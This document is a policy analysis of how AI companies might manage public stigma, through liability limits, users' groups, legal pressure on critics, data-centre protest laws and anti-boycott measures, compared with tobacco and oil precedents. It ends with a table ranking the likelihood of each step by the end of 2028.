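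Two other measures limit lawsuits that stop construction. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a permitting law that gives infrastructure developers more protection against legal challenges, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. A House bill called the Protect American AI Act would go further by letting data centres skip some environmental reviews and sharply limiting lawsuits against them, according to *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the bill. Neither measure would protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its chatbot.

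AI developers disagree about seeking immunity from liability. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so a campaign for immunity would probably begin without Anthropic.

### Groups that speak for users

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, far more than ever joined a smokers' group. Some users are very attached to their chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. An AI company could therefore find real people willing to join a users' group.

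However, smokers joined smokers' rights groups because bans affected them every day, and few proposed AI rules would take a chatbot away from an adult. Many users also oppose data centres or distrust the companies. A users' movement would be more likely to succeed if states required strict age checks or banned popular products such as AI companions. MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025) describes a Montana law on the "right to harness computing power", which protects people's use of computers from government restrictions. A users' group could use that phrase as a slogan, but the law would protect data centre owners as well as individual users.

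No company-funded group claiming to represent AI users is publicly known yet. The closest case is the OpenAI-sponsored Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which claims to speak for families.

### Legal pressure and protest laws

When Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace, it claimed in part that the group's statements had damaged the company's relations with banks, so the suit was a response to stigma as well as to protests at the site. The jury found Greenpeace liable for more than $660 million in 2025, though the judge later cut the sum by about half.

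OpenAI has used a less direct form of legal pressure. In 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them, but some of the demands went further. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, in which OpenAI asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode, which had filed a brief in the Musk case, but the bill had little to do with funding. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

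That reaction suggests that AI companies may hesitate to sue critics partly because their researchers may sympathise with the defendants and can easily find other jobs. More than thirty states, including California, also let people sued over their speech ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early. North Dakota had no such law when Energy Transfer sued there.

Protest laws would spare companies the embarrassment of suing anyone, because prosecutors would bring the cases. Tensions around data centres are rising. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) report threats against local officials and arrests of residents. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported at least 37 arrests as of publication. In *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report that Philadelphia police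 have searched social media for posts against AI data centres.

Tom's Hardware reports that most of the people arrested had behaved peacefully and broken minor rules. One man in Indiana, for example, refused to identify himself before speaking. Heavier penalties for trespassing on construction sites would not affect someone like him. Opponents of data centres are also winning at the ballot box, so they have less reason to break into sites than the pipeline protesters did. That could change if states took decisions about data centres away from local governments.

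Existing critical infrastructure laws might already apply to some data centres. Florida's law covers telecommunications facilities and allows up to five years in prison for entering one that is marked off limits, even if the intruder damages nothing. In May 2026 Louisiana widened its definition of critical infrastructure. The official summary, Louisiana Legislature's *Act 188 (HB 1033)* (2026), says only that the law adds "certain facilities, areas, equipment, and structures", which is too vague to classify it as a data centre law. The findings in ALEC's model bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, stress communications and computer systems. A legislator could easily adapt that language to data centres, but the wording doesn't prove that AI companies asked for it.

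### Penalties for shunning AI

A law that penalised banks for avoiding AI would be the most direct copy of the Texas law, but it is also the least likely step because there is almost no boycott to punish. No large group of lenders or pension funds has refused to finance AI. A bank that turns down a data centre because the local council might block it is managing a risk rather than boycotting the industry. Some people have cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions, but a state can't sensibly penalise consumers for that.

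If a bank turned away an AI company on moral grounds, the company could try to use an existing federal order. In August 2025 Trump ordered bank regulators to act against lenders that refuse customers because they disapprove of the customers' lawful business. The order was not about AI, but the government could adapt it.

Public bodies that shun AI are a more likely target than banks. Trump's December 2025 order threatened to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration dislikes. Extending that threat to states or cities that ban data centres would take only a small change. According to TechRadar, Trump wrote in 2026 that the only reason for a community to refuse a data centre was wanting to end up "backwards and poor", though this insult did not yet carry a penalty.

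### What changes when Democrats control Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so Congress is unlikely to pass a broad shield against AI lawsuits or a law against data centre protests. In April 2026 it was considering eight bills to punish protesters, according to The New Lede's *States challenge right to protest damage to water, land, environment* (2026). Any that have not passed by January will expire. Companies may still get narrower protections attached to a bill that Democrats want. Trump can also issue executive orders and veto strict AI laws.

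The companies could also face more congressional investigations. Senator Ed Markey said after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", Stanciuc reports. If committees obtain internal documents on lobbying or safety, stigma could grow for reasons unrelated to data centres.

Companies will therefore probably put more effort into states and courts. But they can no longer rely on states to be friendly. Liu and colleagues count at least nine states with new Democratic governors who campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres, including Texas, which passed the first anti-boycott law. New York has already imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. Louisiana and other states with strong protest laws are more promising, though winning there would not help a company get permission to build in Ohio.

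Companies can challenge state laws and local bans in court one at a time, as xAI did in Colorado. They don't need a majority in any legislature to sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to worry a small town with little money for legal fees.

### The ranking

The table assumes that stigma keeps growing. The percentages are rough guesses at the chance of each event by the end of 2028, and the order is more reliable than the numbers.

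| Step and what would count | Chance | Main reasons | Sign that the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild regulation: a major donor to Leading the Future endorses a specific federal bill with light duties | 85% | Philip Morris did this; voters want rules; Andreessen Horowitz has offered some | The donors fight even a bill limited to basic disclosure |
| 2. Less visible money: nonprofits that hide their donors handle a larger share of AI political spending than in 2026 | 75% | AI money now hurts candidates; Build American AI already exists | The nonprofits name their donors, or their tax returns show falling income |
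| 3. Limits on liability: a leading developer or its trade group asks for a law that caps or bars claims | 70% | Lawsuits are increasing; senators have seen one such bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta join Anthropic in accepting full liability |
| 4. Groups for users: an AI company or investor funds a group that claims to represent users | 55% | Cheap, with a close tobacco precedent, but few users face restrictions | States restrict popular chatbots and no such group appears |
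| 5. Legal pressure: a leading AI company sues a campaign group over its criticism | 35% | Oil precedent and OpenAI's subpoenas, but staff may object | A company files such a suit in 2027 |
| 6. Protest laws: AI companies or trade groups back heavier penalties for protests at data centres | 30% | Many states have laws to adapt, but opponents mostly use meetings and votes | Several states name data centres in protest bills in 2027 with industry support |
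| 7. Anti-boycott laws: a state penalises lenders or public bodies for avoiding AI | 10% | Clear oil precedent, but investors still want AI shares | A state treasurer draws up a list of banks that refuse AI clients |

The second estimate is the hardest to check because the tactic exists to keep donors' names out of public records. A nonprofit's tax return shows its total income, but often more than a year late.

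### Whether stigma would divide the industry instead

Stigma might lead some companies to break with the rest of the industry or accept rules that really constrain them, but the ranking mainly covers ways they would try to manage or resist it. A split has good precedents in BP, Liggett and eventually Philip Morris, which each broke with their main competitors.

AI companies were divided before stigma became a serious problem, so a wider split is easy to imagine. Companies that depend on a small number of researchers also have more to fear than cigarette makers did from becoming embarrassing places to work. If OpenAI's politics began driving its staff to a rival, the company could change its position quickly.

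The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so the company's support for rules drew criticism instead of protecting it. Some of the signers run AI businesses. If companies that support binding rules attract as much contempt as those that oppose them, stigma gives opponents little reason to change sides, and competitors may find it more useful to stigmatize one another.

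Binding rules are most likely for data centres, since companies can't build them without permission and communities have shown that they will refuse. Real concessions on the models themselves are less likely but still plausible. There is perhaps a one in four chance that, by the end of 2028, a major donor to Leading the Future will back a specific bill that lets the government block the release of a dangerous model, and will keep backing it after the bill has a realistic chance of passing. Companies could also make concessions and fight at the same time. Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes while it was still fighting the government's fraud case in court.
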